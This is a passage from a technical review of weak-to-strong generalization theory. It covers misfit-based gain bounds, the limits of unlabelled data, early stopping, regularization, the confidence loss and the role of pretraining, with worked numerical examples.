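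The weak model learns from a limited number of noisy labelled examples, so its weights on the design features are slightly wrong. Its mistakes therefore depend on the car's design and are almost independent of the logo. For a student that uses only the logo, they act like independent label noise. If the student fits $d_s$ features to $N$ weak labels, roughly a fraction $d_s/N$ of this part of the error remains, which would be 1% with 20 features and 2,000 weak labels.

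Although the student can't average mistakes over several supervisors, it can average them over cars. The supervisor makes different mistakes on two cars with the same logo but different designs, and those mistakes cancel even though each is a fixed function of the photograph.

Mistakes in features that both models use don't cancel out, and training on more weak labels only makes the student copy them more precisely. A student therefore benefits from using different features from its supervisor, as long as those features suit the task. This is consistent with *Great Models Think Alike*, which found that gains tend to be smaller when the student and supervisor are more similar.

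### Omissions, copies and harmless overfitting

A supervisor can also be wrong because it lacks a feature. Suppose a flat's price depends on its size $u$ and on whether it is near a station ($z=\pm1$), and the true price is $5u+3z$. A supervisor without the station feature estimates $5u$, which gives a squared error of 9. The student has both features, so it can represent the true price. But the weak labels don't depend on $z$, so the student learns a weight of zero for it and also estimates $5u$. The misfit and the gain are therefore both zero. The same student would have no error if it were trained on true labels.

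Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, build a theory around this kind of omission. They analyse linear functions on fixed features and divide each model's features into two parts. The principal part consists of the main directions in which the features vary, which a reasonably sized training sample reflects accurately. The rest has little overall influence on new inputs.

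They measure the shortfall from weak supervision by what they call the prediction gap, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels. The supervisor's errors add to this gap if they lie in directions that the strong model's principal features cover and the weak model's miss, like the station in the example. Directions that neither model covers don't add to the gap, because the student would have missed them even with true labels.

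The prediction gap measures how far the student falls short of its strong ceiling, not how much it gains over its supervisor. A student with a gap of zero could still be worse than its supervisor if the ceiling is low. If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the prediction gap is about equal to the student's error.

The minor features explain how a student can fit all of its weak labels and still correct some of them. The student can use these many features to memorize the labels of individual training examples, including the wrong ones. The features contribute almost nothing on a new input, so the memorized mistakes have little effect on its predictions. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Xue and colleagues criticize the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues for explaining correction only by the student's failure to fit wrong labels. In their account, a student can have no misfit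 on its training examples but substantial misfit on new inputs, so misfit should be measured on new inputs, as Charikar and colleagues did.

The theory can also be used to predict the student's performance without labels for the task. Xue and colleagues compute how much of the strong model's principal features lies outside the weak model's, using only the two models' activations on unlabelled inputs. Across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, they report a strong correlation between this measure and the student's performance. Their experiments included fine-tuning entire language models, which the linear theory does not cover.

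This result is useful, but a correlation across many pairs of models doesn't show that any particular student will beat its supervisor. Supervisor quality may also explain part of the correlation. A more capable weak model probably covers more of the strong model's features, and we would expect it to produce a better student simply because it is more capable.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

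Li and Cai prove that without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student gains. In the formula $\|q\|^2 - 2\langle y,q\rangle$, the first term depends only on the two models' predictions, but the second depends on how much of what the student discards is true, and computing that requires information about the truth.

Their example uses three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One supervisor predicts $2u+z+v$ and the other predicts $-2u+z-v$. The truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12u-v$ in the other. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are identical in the two worlds, and every misfit is 1.

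| | Error if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Error if the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1, $2u+z+v$ | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student, $2u+z$ | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2, $-2u+z-v$ | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student, $-2u+z$ | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |

Supervisor 1's student discards the $v$ term. In the first world that term is correct, so the student is worse than its supervisor by 1. In the second world it has the wrong sign, so the student is better by 3. Because nothing observable distinguishes the worlds, any method of predicting whether this student outperforms its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The example is not degenerate, since a student trained on true labels beats both supervisors in either world.

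The choice between supervisors is just as uncertain. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second, and the student's error is then 2. Without true labels, the safest choice is to weight them equally, which gives an error of 2.25 in both worlds, still lower than either supervisor's.

If the truth lies in the student's class, the gain equals the misfit, so unlabelled data are enough to compute it, but not to choose a supervisor. For example, whether the truth is $\tfrac12u$ or $-\tfrac12u$, supervisor 1's student gains exactly 1, but its error is 3.25 in one case and 7.25 in the other.

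Knowing how the supervisors learned isn't enough to determine whether a student will gain or lose, either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the analyst knows that each of two supervisors is the best possible fit to the truth using a single feature. Both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds, yet the first one's student gains 1/6 in one world and loses 5/2 in the other.

These results don't contradict the success of the predictor that Xue and colleagues propose. The predictor also assumes that the tasks people care about depend on the models' main features in a fairly ordinary way, which may well be true of most language tasks. Li and Cai's theorem implies that unlabelled data alone can't show whether this assumption holds for a new task.

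A small set of true labels can settle the question. On one labelled example with true answer $Y$, the difference between the supervisor's and the student's squared errors is

$$(\tilde y-Y)^2-(f-Y)^2 = \tilde y^2 - f^2 - 2Y(\tilde y-f).$$

The average of the first two terms can be estimated from unlabelled data, so only the last term requires true labels. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many features the student has, but it grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. This helps with tasks where experts can check a few hundred answers, but not with work that no person can judge.

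### Classification and other losses

Squared error is convenient for theory, but most weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy, and one can improve while the other gets worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the supervisor mislabels 160 of the 250 inputs in the small group and 40 of the 750 in the large one. If a correct label is coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the student can predict any single number for each group, its best fit to the weak labels is their average in each group, which is 0.36 in the small group and about 0.95 in the large one.

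The supervisor's squared error is 0.20, the misfit is about 0.095 and the student's squared error is about 0.105, as the theorem requires. But if the student has to choose a label, it rounds 0.36 to 0, and its error rate is 25%, as before, which is higher than the supervisor's 20%. Charikar and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover classification.

Other work has extended the relation between misfit and gain to other losses, including a 2025 paper by Mulgund and Pabbaraju. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy. They prove that the student's error satisfies

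$$E_{\text{sup}} - C\sqrt{m} \;\le\; E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{sup}} + C\sqrt{m},$$

where $E_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervisor's error, $m$ is the misfit and $C$ is a positive constant.

This is much weaker than the result for squared loss, because the student can be better or worse than its supervisor. The lower bound still limits the student's improvement to a multiple of the square root of the misfit, which training tries to minimize. As Yao and colleagues point out, weak-to-strong training therefore works against its own goal if it runs to completion.

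A similar bound covers calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The student's and the supervisor's calibration errors, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, can differ by at most $2\sqrt{1-e^{-m}}$. This bound is loose, since a misfit $m$ of only 0.05 allows a difference of about 0.44. In experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia models learned to predict the less harmful of two replies. Students of larger supervisors were more accurate, and larger students tended to be less well calibrated.

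Yao and colleagues recover the stronger result, that the gain is at least the misfit, for regression with a loss based on KL divergence. They treat a model's outputs over all inputs as one probability distribution, and their proof needs an extra assumption about how confident the models are. Neither the loss nor the assumption closely matches how developers fine-tune language models.

### A student that can represent every mistake

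The geometric account requires a student that can represent the truth, at least approximately, but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. As students become more capable, the first condition becomes easier to meet and the second becomes harder.

Consider what happens when the student gains one new feature $\varphi$ that is orthogonal to its existing ones and has a mean square of 1. Its error changes by

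$$\langle h,\varphi\rangle^2 - \langle y,\varphi\rangle^2.$$

The new feature helps if the truth depends on it more than the supervisor's error does. In the flats example, the true price is $5u$ and the supervisor estimates $6u+2v$. The true price doesn't depend on the photograph feature $v$, so a student that acquires it only copies more of the supervisor's error, and its own error rises from 1 to 5. If the true price were $5u+3v$ and the supervisor estimated $6u+5v$, acquiring $v$ would lower the student's error from 10 to 5.

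In both cases the student can now represent the truth and all of the supervisor's mistakes, so it has the supervisor's error of 5 and the gain is zero. If the student can represent all the mistakes but not all of the truth, the gain is negative, and the student's error exceeds the supervisor's by $\|y_{\text{out}}\|^2$.

This explains why students barely improved on their supervisors when Burns and colleagues trained nested linear probes. The supervisor there has no features that the student lacks, so the student can represent all of the supervisor's mistakes. On this account, a student improves on its supervisor because it can't represent some of those mistakes, and its additional knowledge helps only by letting it represent the truth.

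This is hard to reconcile with the results on language tasks, where larger students recovered more of the performance gap. But if larger models group questions more by meaning, then pretrained models lose some features as they get larger, as well as gaining new ones, and a larger model's features don't include all of a smaller model's.

The linear picture may also be too coarse. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a large language model behaves much like fitting a linear function of features derived from the network's gradients. But the model has one such feature for each of its billions of parameters, and a linear function of that many features can fit almost any labels on a few thousand examples. A hard boundary between what the student can and can't represent would then exclude almost nothing. The filtering would have to come from the difference between major and minor features,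 or from limits on training, such as early stopping, that keep the student from using all its features.

With such soft limits, the student's error may not split into transmitted and filtered error, because that split holds for every truth and every supervisor only if training finds the closest function in a subspace. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves whatever value it fits. If the truth is 1, training on true labels produces a prediction of ½, while training on labels from a supervisor that predicts 2 produces a perfect student. The weak labels do better because the supervisor's overestimate cancels the learner's shrinkage. For students of this kind, the error after training on true labels is not a lower bound, which is enough to explain a PGR above 1.

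The same reasoning applies to human raters who prefer answers that sound authoritative. Whether a student inherits this preference depends on how strongly its main features represent an authoritative tone and how much the correct labels depend on that tone. An authoritative tone is probably some evidence that an answer is correct, so the student should give it some weight, but the weak labels would teach it to give the tone too much.

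## The number of weak labels, training time and regularization

Burns and colleagues argue that unlimited weak labels lead to a PGR of zero. This requires a student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes, enough labels to determine the supervisor's answer on every input, training that runs until the fit is perfect, and nothing in the loss that favours a different answer. Experiments rarely meet these conditions. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained their language-task students for at most two epochs (passes through the data) and their reward models for one. A student may therefore improve on its supervisor because training stops before it has fully learned to imitate the supervisor.

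### Linear students that fit every weak label

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates the effect of the number of labels. The supervisor and student are both weighted sums of $p$ features, trained without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from $n$ noisy true labels. Because $n$ is smaller than $p$, many sets of weights fit these labels exactly, and the training rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The student learns by the same rule from $m$ new inputs that the supervisor has labelled.

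The student's labels determine its weights only in the directions that its $m$ inputs span, and the rule sets the weights in all other directions to zero. If $m$ is at least $p$, the inputs span every direction and the student copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, the student lacks part of the supervisor's weights, which contain both knowledge and mistakes.

If all features vary equally, this loss is almost never useful. On average the student keeps a share $m/p$ of everything, and its expected error works out as

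$$\frac{m}{p}\,E_{\text{sup}} + \Big(1-\frac{m}{p}\Big)E_0,$$

where $E_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervisor's error and $E_0$ is the error of always predicting zero. Such a student can beat only a supervisor that is worse than no model at all.

If some features vary more than others, the student's inputs capture the high-variance directions more fully. So the student keeps more of what the supervisor learned in those directions and loses more of what it learned in the low-variance ones, where noise can dominate the supervisor's weights. The paper tests this with 400 features and 200 true labels. The variance of the $i$-th feature is $i^{-a}$, so a larger $a$ concentrates the variance in fewer features. The table gives approximate results from 1,000 simulated runs per setting.

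| Variance exponent $a$ | Noise variance in the true labels | Weak labels with which the student is worse | Weak labels with which it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 1–17 | 18–399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | None | 1–399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1–38 | 39–399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 3–29 | 1–2 and 30–399 |

With too few labels, the student loses too much of what the supervisor had learned. A noisier supervisor is easier to outperform because more of what the student loses is error. The gain shrinks towards zero as $m$ approaches 400, so the upper end of each range is where the student becomes a copy of the supervisor.

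The theory explains why the lower thresholds differ. For $a$ below 2, any label count that is a fixed share of $p$ gives a gain when $p$ is large. The student can still fail with only a few labels, and the number it needs grows like $(1/\sigma^2)^{1/(a-1)}$ as the noise variance $\sigma^2$ shrinks. For $a$ between 2 and about 2.41, the threshold is itself a share of $p$. In the simulated setting with $a=2.2$ and $p=400$, it is about 8.4%, or 34 labels, which is a little below the simulated crossing.

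These numbers don't carry over to language models, because the inputs here are Gaussian and the true answer gives every feature about the same weight, however little the feature varies.

A second setup in the same paper gives the student more capacity. The supervisor and student each receive the input only through their own set of random features, and the supervisor's errors come entirely from having too few features. In one case, the inputs have 400 dimensions, 20 of which matter for the answer, and the supervisor has 16 features while the student has 320. The paper's formulas imply that the student outperforms the supervisor with about 45 to 143 weak labels, does worse with about 143 to 650, and outperforms it again with more than about 650.

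The student does worst when it has about as many labels as features, because only one set of weights can then fit the labels exactly, and those weights are usually erratic. Beyond 650 labels, more labels only make the student's estimate steadier. The student still cannot copy its supervisor, because its 320 features do not cover all 400 dimensions. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

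### Memorized labels and early correction

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a classification task in which the number of labels and the length of training both matter. Each input has two patches with cues about its class and one patch of random noise. Cues can be easy or hard. A hard cue is a pattern that indicates the same class whether its sign is positive or negative. The supervisor is a linear model, so the two signs cancel out and it can only guess on inputs whose cues are both hard. The student is a two-layer network that can recognize both signs.

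The student can fit a weak label by learning a cue or by memorizing the example's noise patch. When labels are scarce, memorization dominates, and the student eventually fits all of its labels, including the wrong ones. This overfitting is benign, as in the theory of Xue and colleagues, if the student also learns the hard cues. To learn them, it needs inputs that contain both easy and hard cues, which the supervisor labels correctly. Shin and colleagues call these inputs overlap points.

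Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the ratio

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ is the share of inputs with both cues, $\|\nu\|$ is the strength of the hard cue, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $d$ is the dimension of a patch. Above one constant the student's error is close to zero. Below another, it is wrong on at least 12% of the inputs that have only hard cues. Halving the share of inputs with both cues therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. The second result doesn't prove that the student fails to improve, since the supervisor is wrong on 50% of the hard-only inputs.

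When labels are abundant, the cues repeat so often that the student learns them before it can memorize any noise. Early in training, it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. There is no proof of what happens if training continues, but Oh and colleagues observed it in simulations. Their supervisor was 85.1% accurate, about what a model gets if it is right on the 70% of inputs with an easy cue and guesses on the rest.

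| Weak labels | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fits every weak label, but its test accuracy stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Test accuracy rises more slowly than training accuracy but ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Test accuracy is nearly perfect early on, then falls as the student fits the wrong labels |

In the last case, the student at its best agreed with its weak labels about as often as the supervisor was right, as a perfect student would. The later decline probably comes from how the loss weights examples. Once the student fits the correct labels confidently, they contribute little to further updates, which then come mostly from the wrong labels. About half of the hard-only inputs have wrong labels, and training on these weakens what the student has learned about the hard cues.

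Oh and colleagues also tried a task built from handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed to act as hard cues. The supervisor was a small network and the student a larger convolutional one. The student's gain was −1.4 points with 500 weak labels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. The theory predicts this rise and fall, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation between 1.2 and 4 points across five runs, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

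More labels hurt only if the student fits them all. In the linear model, where training always runs to the end, adding labels eventually removes the gain. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, the largest set of labels produced the best student if training stopped in time.

### Early stopping as a filter

Early stopping can also produce a gain when the number of weak labels is unlimited. Medvedev and colleagues showed this in 2025 for random feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. Their student is much wider than their supervisor. The supervisor is trained perfectly on the truth, so its only errors come from its limited width. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same setup and derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time.

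Such a student learns different components of its supervisor's function at different speeds. If component $i$ has speed $\psi_i$, then after training for a time $t$ the student has learned a share

$$1-e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of the supervisor's value for that component. As an illustration, suppose the truth consists of one component of size 1 with speed 1. The supervisor gets this component right but adds a mistake of size 0.5 in a component with speed 0.01, so its squared error is 0.25.

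| Training time | Share of the truth learned | Share of the mistake copied | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.039 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.247 |

The student outperforms its supervisor for a long stretch of training but ends up copying it. If it instead learned the supervisor's mistake first, early stopping would make it worse than the supervisor.

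Oliveira and Paquette also show how large the gain can be. Measure errors as a share of the target's mean square, and let $p_j$ be the share of the target that lies in component $j$. Averaged over the random features it might have drawn, the supervisor falls short on component $j$ by a share $a_j$, which is small for fast components and close to 1 for those beyond its capacity. Its error is then

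$$E_{\text{sup}} = \sum_j p_j a_j = \sum_j p_j a_j^2 + \sum_j p_j a_j(1-a_j).$$

The first sum on the right is the systematic shortfall. The second is variation that depends on which features this particular supervisor drew. Early stopping can filter out much of the variation, but it can't restore the shortfall because the labels don't contain the missing part. Since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average,

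$$E_{\text{student}} \;\ge\; \sum_j p_j a_j^2 \;\ge\; E_{\text{sup}}^2.$$

A supervisor with 1% error can therefore at best produce a student with 0.01% error. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a lower bound of the same form in 2025.

For some targets, a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor. Suppose the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the supervisor has $d^3$ neurons, and the target is a pure degree-two pattern, roughly a quadratic function. The supervisor's error then shrinks like $1/d$. If training stops after a time of order $d^3\log d$, the student's error shrinks like $1/d^2$. If training continues for a time of order $d^5\log d$, the student fits the supervisor's mistakes and its error shrinks only like $1/d$.

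Targets that mix several patterns are harder. If a share of the target proportional to $1/d$ is a degree-four pattern, a supervisor with $d^3$ neurons can't learn that part. The student can't either, and it improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. A supervisor with $d^5$ neurons can learn both parts, but the student learns them at different times. By the time it has learned a very small degree-four part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. If the degree-four part is of order $d^{-5}$, the supervisor's error is of order $d^{-3}$ and the best student's is of order $d^{-5}$, not $d^{-6}$.

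These results concern approximate formulas for the two errors. Oliveira and Paquette assume, but do not prove, that they hold for real networks of this type. Their simulations with up to 28 input dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

### Penalties on the student's weights

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use it to train both the supervisor and the student, each with its own penalty. All the features in their setting have the same variance, so the filtering by variance described above plays no role.

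In the simplest case, the student has unlimited weak labels, and its weights are the supervisor's divided by $1+\lambda_s$, where $\lambda_s$ is the student's penalty. Suppose there are four true labels for every feature, the noise variance is 1, and the squares of the true weights sum to 1. A supervisor without a penalty has an error of about 0.33 on top of the unavoidable noise, because its weights are the true weights plus random errors. A student with $\lambda_s = 1/3$ multiplies the supervisor's weights by 0.75, which lowers the error to $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 \times 0.33$, or 0.25. The student improves on the supervisor even though it has unlimited labels and can represent the supervisor exactly, because the penalty keeps it from fitting the labels exactly.

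The supervisor could have made this improvement itself by using the best penalty, 0.25 here, which would bring its error to about 0.24. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student with an ordinary ridge penalty never beats a supervisor whose penalty is at or above the best value. Below that value, a student with more weak labels than features always beats the supervisor if its own penalty is small enough. A student with fewer labels than features loses information, as in the linear model above, so it can win only if the supervisor's penalty is further below the best value. With 500 features, 2,000 true labels, 416 weak labels and a noise variance of 4, the best penalty for the supervisor is 1. By Moniri and Hassani's formulas, the student can then win only if the supervisor's penalty is below about 0.33.

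In this account, part of a measured gain may come only from correcting errors caused by poor training of the supervisor. Any weak-to-strong experiment would benefit from checking whether better regularization of the supervisor closes the gap, since that would take less compute than training a larger model.

A student can outperform even the best-regularized supervisor if the student's penalty suits the task better. Moniri and Hassani model this with a penalty that is lighter in one direction. In simulations, the student never outperformed the supervisor when this direction was unrelated to the truth, but it did at some penalties when the two were closely aligned. Such a penalty requires prior information about the task.

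In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this line of work to stochastic gradient descent. They analyse linear regression in which the student sees each input once. In their account, the student filters out noise that training left in the supervisor's weights.

A small number of labels, early stopping and the student's order of learning mainly affect directions that the student learns slowly or that its data barely cover. They help if the supervisor's mistakes lie in those directions. But when Burns and colleagues put the wrong labels on the longest questions, the student learned these mistakes early in training, so stopping early would have prevented few of them.

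### Overfitting within one epoch

In the 2023 experiments, language models also did worse when they trained on weak labels for too long. In reward modelling, students close in size to their supervisors usually improved throughout training. Students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate on true labels at first, but their accuracy began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning rules that predict the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs rather than memorizing individual labels.

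To measure how much overfitting to weak labels hurts the student, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on true labels. This method can't be used in practice, because the premise is that no true labels exist. In reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training, and by about 10 over stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Stopping based on weak labels thus recovered only about a third of the loss, as expected if a student that copies its supervisor's mistakes keeps getting better at predicting held-out weak labels. The gains from stopping on true labels may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

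Burns and colleagues also tried standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely. None of these gave a significant improvement over plain fine-tuning in preliminary tests:

- stronger weight decay, which like the ridge penalty pulls weights towards zero
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- LoRA, which restricts how fine-tuning can change each layer's weights
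- a loss function designed for noisy labels
- random noise added to the weak labels

An extra term that rewarded the student for answering a question and its paraphrase the same way did not help either, at least on the few language datasets tested. This is some evidence against the idea that students correct mistakes by treating paraphrases alike, although the student may already have been consistent enough without it.

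They did not tune these methods thoroughly, and they suggest that regularization may matter more when students are good at fitting the weak labels, which theirs were not. Another possible explanation, consistent with the theory, is that the supervisors here did not fit their own training data too closely, which is the problem a uniform penalty mostly corrects.

### The confidence loss

The method that worked best on language tasks rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "correct" and $q(x)$ the supervisor's soft label. The confidence loss is

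$$L = (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,q(x)\big) + w\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,\hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current answer turned into a hard label. It is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ rises from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels first and only then starts to rely on itself.

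Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into one:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\;(1-w)\,q(x) + w\,\hat f(x)\big).$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With a weight of $w=0.75$ on the student's own hard label, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75 = 0.8$, so the student's probability barely has to change. When $w$ is at least 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side of one half from the student's hard label, however confident the supervisor is. A weak label can then lower the student's confidence but can't directly reverse its answer, though training on other examples still can.

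The confidence loss resembles two older methods. Bootstrapping, which Reed and colleagues proposed for noisy labels in 2014, also trains a model on a mixture of the given label and the model's own prediction. Entropy minimization, which Grandvalet and Bengio described in 2004 for learning from partly labelled data, pushes a model's predictions towards 0 or 1 on the assumption that most examples clearly belong to one class. The second term of the confidence loss has the same effect. When Burns and colleagues rewarded confidence with a plain entropy term instead, the results were generally worse than with their main loss.

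With such methods, a model can become confident by giving every input the same answer. The threshold is meant to prevent this. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each training batch counts as "correct", because they had balanced the two answers in their datasets. The threshold usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings. It is impractical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing text.

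The confidence loss raised median PGR at the widest gap between the models from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the timing of early stopping less important. When the gap was large, stopping at the best possible time added only about 5 points of PGR over stopping based on weak labels, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few settings their predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the weak labels used in training.

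The confidence loss helps the student keep its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. It therefore improves results if the student is right more often than its supervisor on the questions where they disagree, and does harm otherwise. This explains why it works best when the student is much more capable than the supervisor. It also depends on the student not having learned the supervisor's mistakes during the first phase of training, and it helped little when the supervisor's answer was written into the prompt.

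Results on open models are less dramatic. *Great Models Think Alike* trained all its students with the confidence loss, and its average accuracies imply a PGR of about 0.46. But its students were at most nine times the size of their supervisors, a much smaller gap than the one at which the 2023 result appeared. Because every student used the loss, these averages also don't show how much it contributed.

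## What pretraining contributes

The confidence loss helps only if the student's own answers are worth keeping, and those answers come from pretraining. Burns and colleagues are hopeful about weak supervision because they think a weak supervisor only has to elicit what a strong model already knows from pretraining, not teach it new abilities.

This view claims that the student is more capable than its supervisor and that it already has the relevant knowledge. The student is more capable if it has better features or more capacity to learn. It has the relevant knowledge if, before seeing any weak label, it already holds the concept the labels are meant to convey, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. A wide network with random weights has capacity but no concepts. An image network pretrained on everyday photographs may have features good enough for learning to recognize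 cancer in tissue images, yet have no concept of cancer. Xu, James and Ryu experimented with such a network, and it learned the concept well only from true labels.

### Selecting a concept

Suppose that pretraining has left the student with a list of concepts, each of which gives every input a label, and that the truth is on the list. Fine-tuning on weak labels then amounts to choosing the concept that matches them most often. If the supervisor's error rate is $\alpha$, the truth matches a share $1-\alpha$ of the labels. Take a rival concept $c$ that differs from the truth on a set $D$ of inputs, and let $E$ be the set that the supervisor gets wrong. With two classes,

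$$P(c = \tilde y) = 1-\alpha + P(D \cap E) - P(D \setminus E).$$

The rival matches one more of the supervisor's labels than the truth does for each mislabeled example on which the two differ, and one fewer for each correctly labeled example on which they differ. It therefore fits the supervisor's labels better than the truth does only if more than half of these differences are on mislabeled examples.

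For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions, and the student has a concept of answers that sound authoritative. If this concept differs from the truth on 30% of questions, including 12 points where the supervisor is also wrong, it matches 74% of the weak labels. The truth matches 80%, so the student learns the truth and corrects every mistake. If the concept instead differs from the truth on 25% of questions, including 18 points where the supervisor is also wrong, it matches 91% of the weak labels. The student then learns the concept and is wrong on 25% of questions.

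The supervisor's mistakes can be consistent and depend on the input, but they do no harm unless some concept on the student's list matches them. Noisy-label theory is more pessimistic because a flexible student's list always includes a concept that reproduces the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

Selection also takes few labels. If every rival matches the weak labels less often than the truth by a margin of at least $g$, then

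$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{g^2}$$

randomly drawn examples are enough to pick the truth from among $M$ rivals, except with probability $\delta$. With a margin of 30 points, about 410 labels suffice for a million rivals at a 1% risk. A fine-tuned network doesn't literally hold a list, but the calculation shows why a few thousand weak labels might be plenty for selecting a concept and far too few for teaching one.

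### Evidence from language models

If a model has already learned a concept, a prompt should be able to elicit it. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of their language tasks by putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Most models did poorly, but on many tasks, prompting the largest ones was competitive with fine-tuning them on true labels. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, so these models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

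The researchers then used a weak supervisor's labels in the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with true labels and rose with the quality of the supervisor. For the largest students, prompting with five weak labels worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than either.

Another experiment used only correct labels, but only on easy examples. On the language tasks, large models trained this way often did well on the full test, although adding harder examples usually helped. In chess, training on easy puzzles brought out skill the models already had and raised their average accuracy. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the trained models did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

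Fine-tuning on weak labels also seems to make a concept easier to read from the network. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy using the original model's activations, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on true labels. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%. This was noticeably better than the student's own answers after weak fine-tuning, so the student's activations contained more information about the true labels than its answers did. Extracting that information with a probe requires true labels, however.

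In reward modelling, where students had recovered little of the gap, the researchers first trained the models to predict the text of the chat replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred, and then trained them on the weak labels. The extra stage raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the best possible time, it brought PGR to about 30–40%. The stage used no preference labels, so it may have helped by making relevant concepts more prominent. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself contained good behaviour.

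The same problem affects the language results. The pretraining text very probably contained science questions like those in the tests, along with people's answers to them. In that case, the weak labels selected a concept that people had already demonstrated many times. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge may not be written down anywhere, for instance if the model acquired it through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic. They suspect that the overlap between pretraining text and test questions helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

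### Image features learned without labels

The experiment with AlexNet avoids this overlap. Its students were probes on networks pretrained with DINO, which learns from unlabeled photographs, so pretraining did not include the classification task. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others. The probe on the larger network, ViT-B/8, still beat AlexNet by almost 8 points.

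A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled examples of the task during pretraining. The result is weaker evidence that the student had already learned the concepts. DINO's features may group photographs of the same kind of object together, in which case the probe only had to learn which label goes with each group. But a probe also has to learn a weight for every feature and class, and its gain could come from better features alone. ImageNet's categories are also easy for people to see and name, which may not be true of the concepts that matter in superhuman work.

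### Pretraining as a starting direction

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a model in which pretraining supplies a single concept. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers, with variance $1+\lambda$ along one direction $v$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The true label is $f(v_*\cdot x)$ for some direction $v_*$. The supervisor uses the same $f$ with a somewhat wrong direction, and the student has to find its own direction $w$. All the directions are unit vectors.

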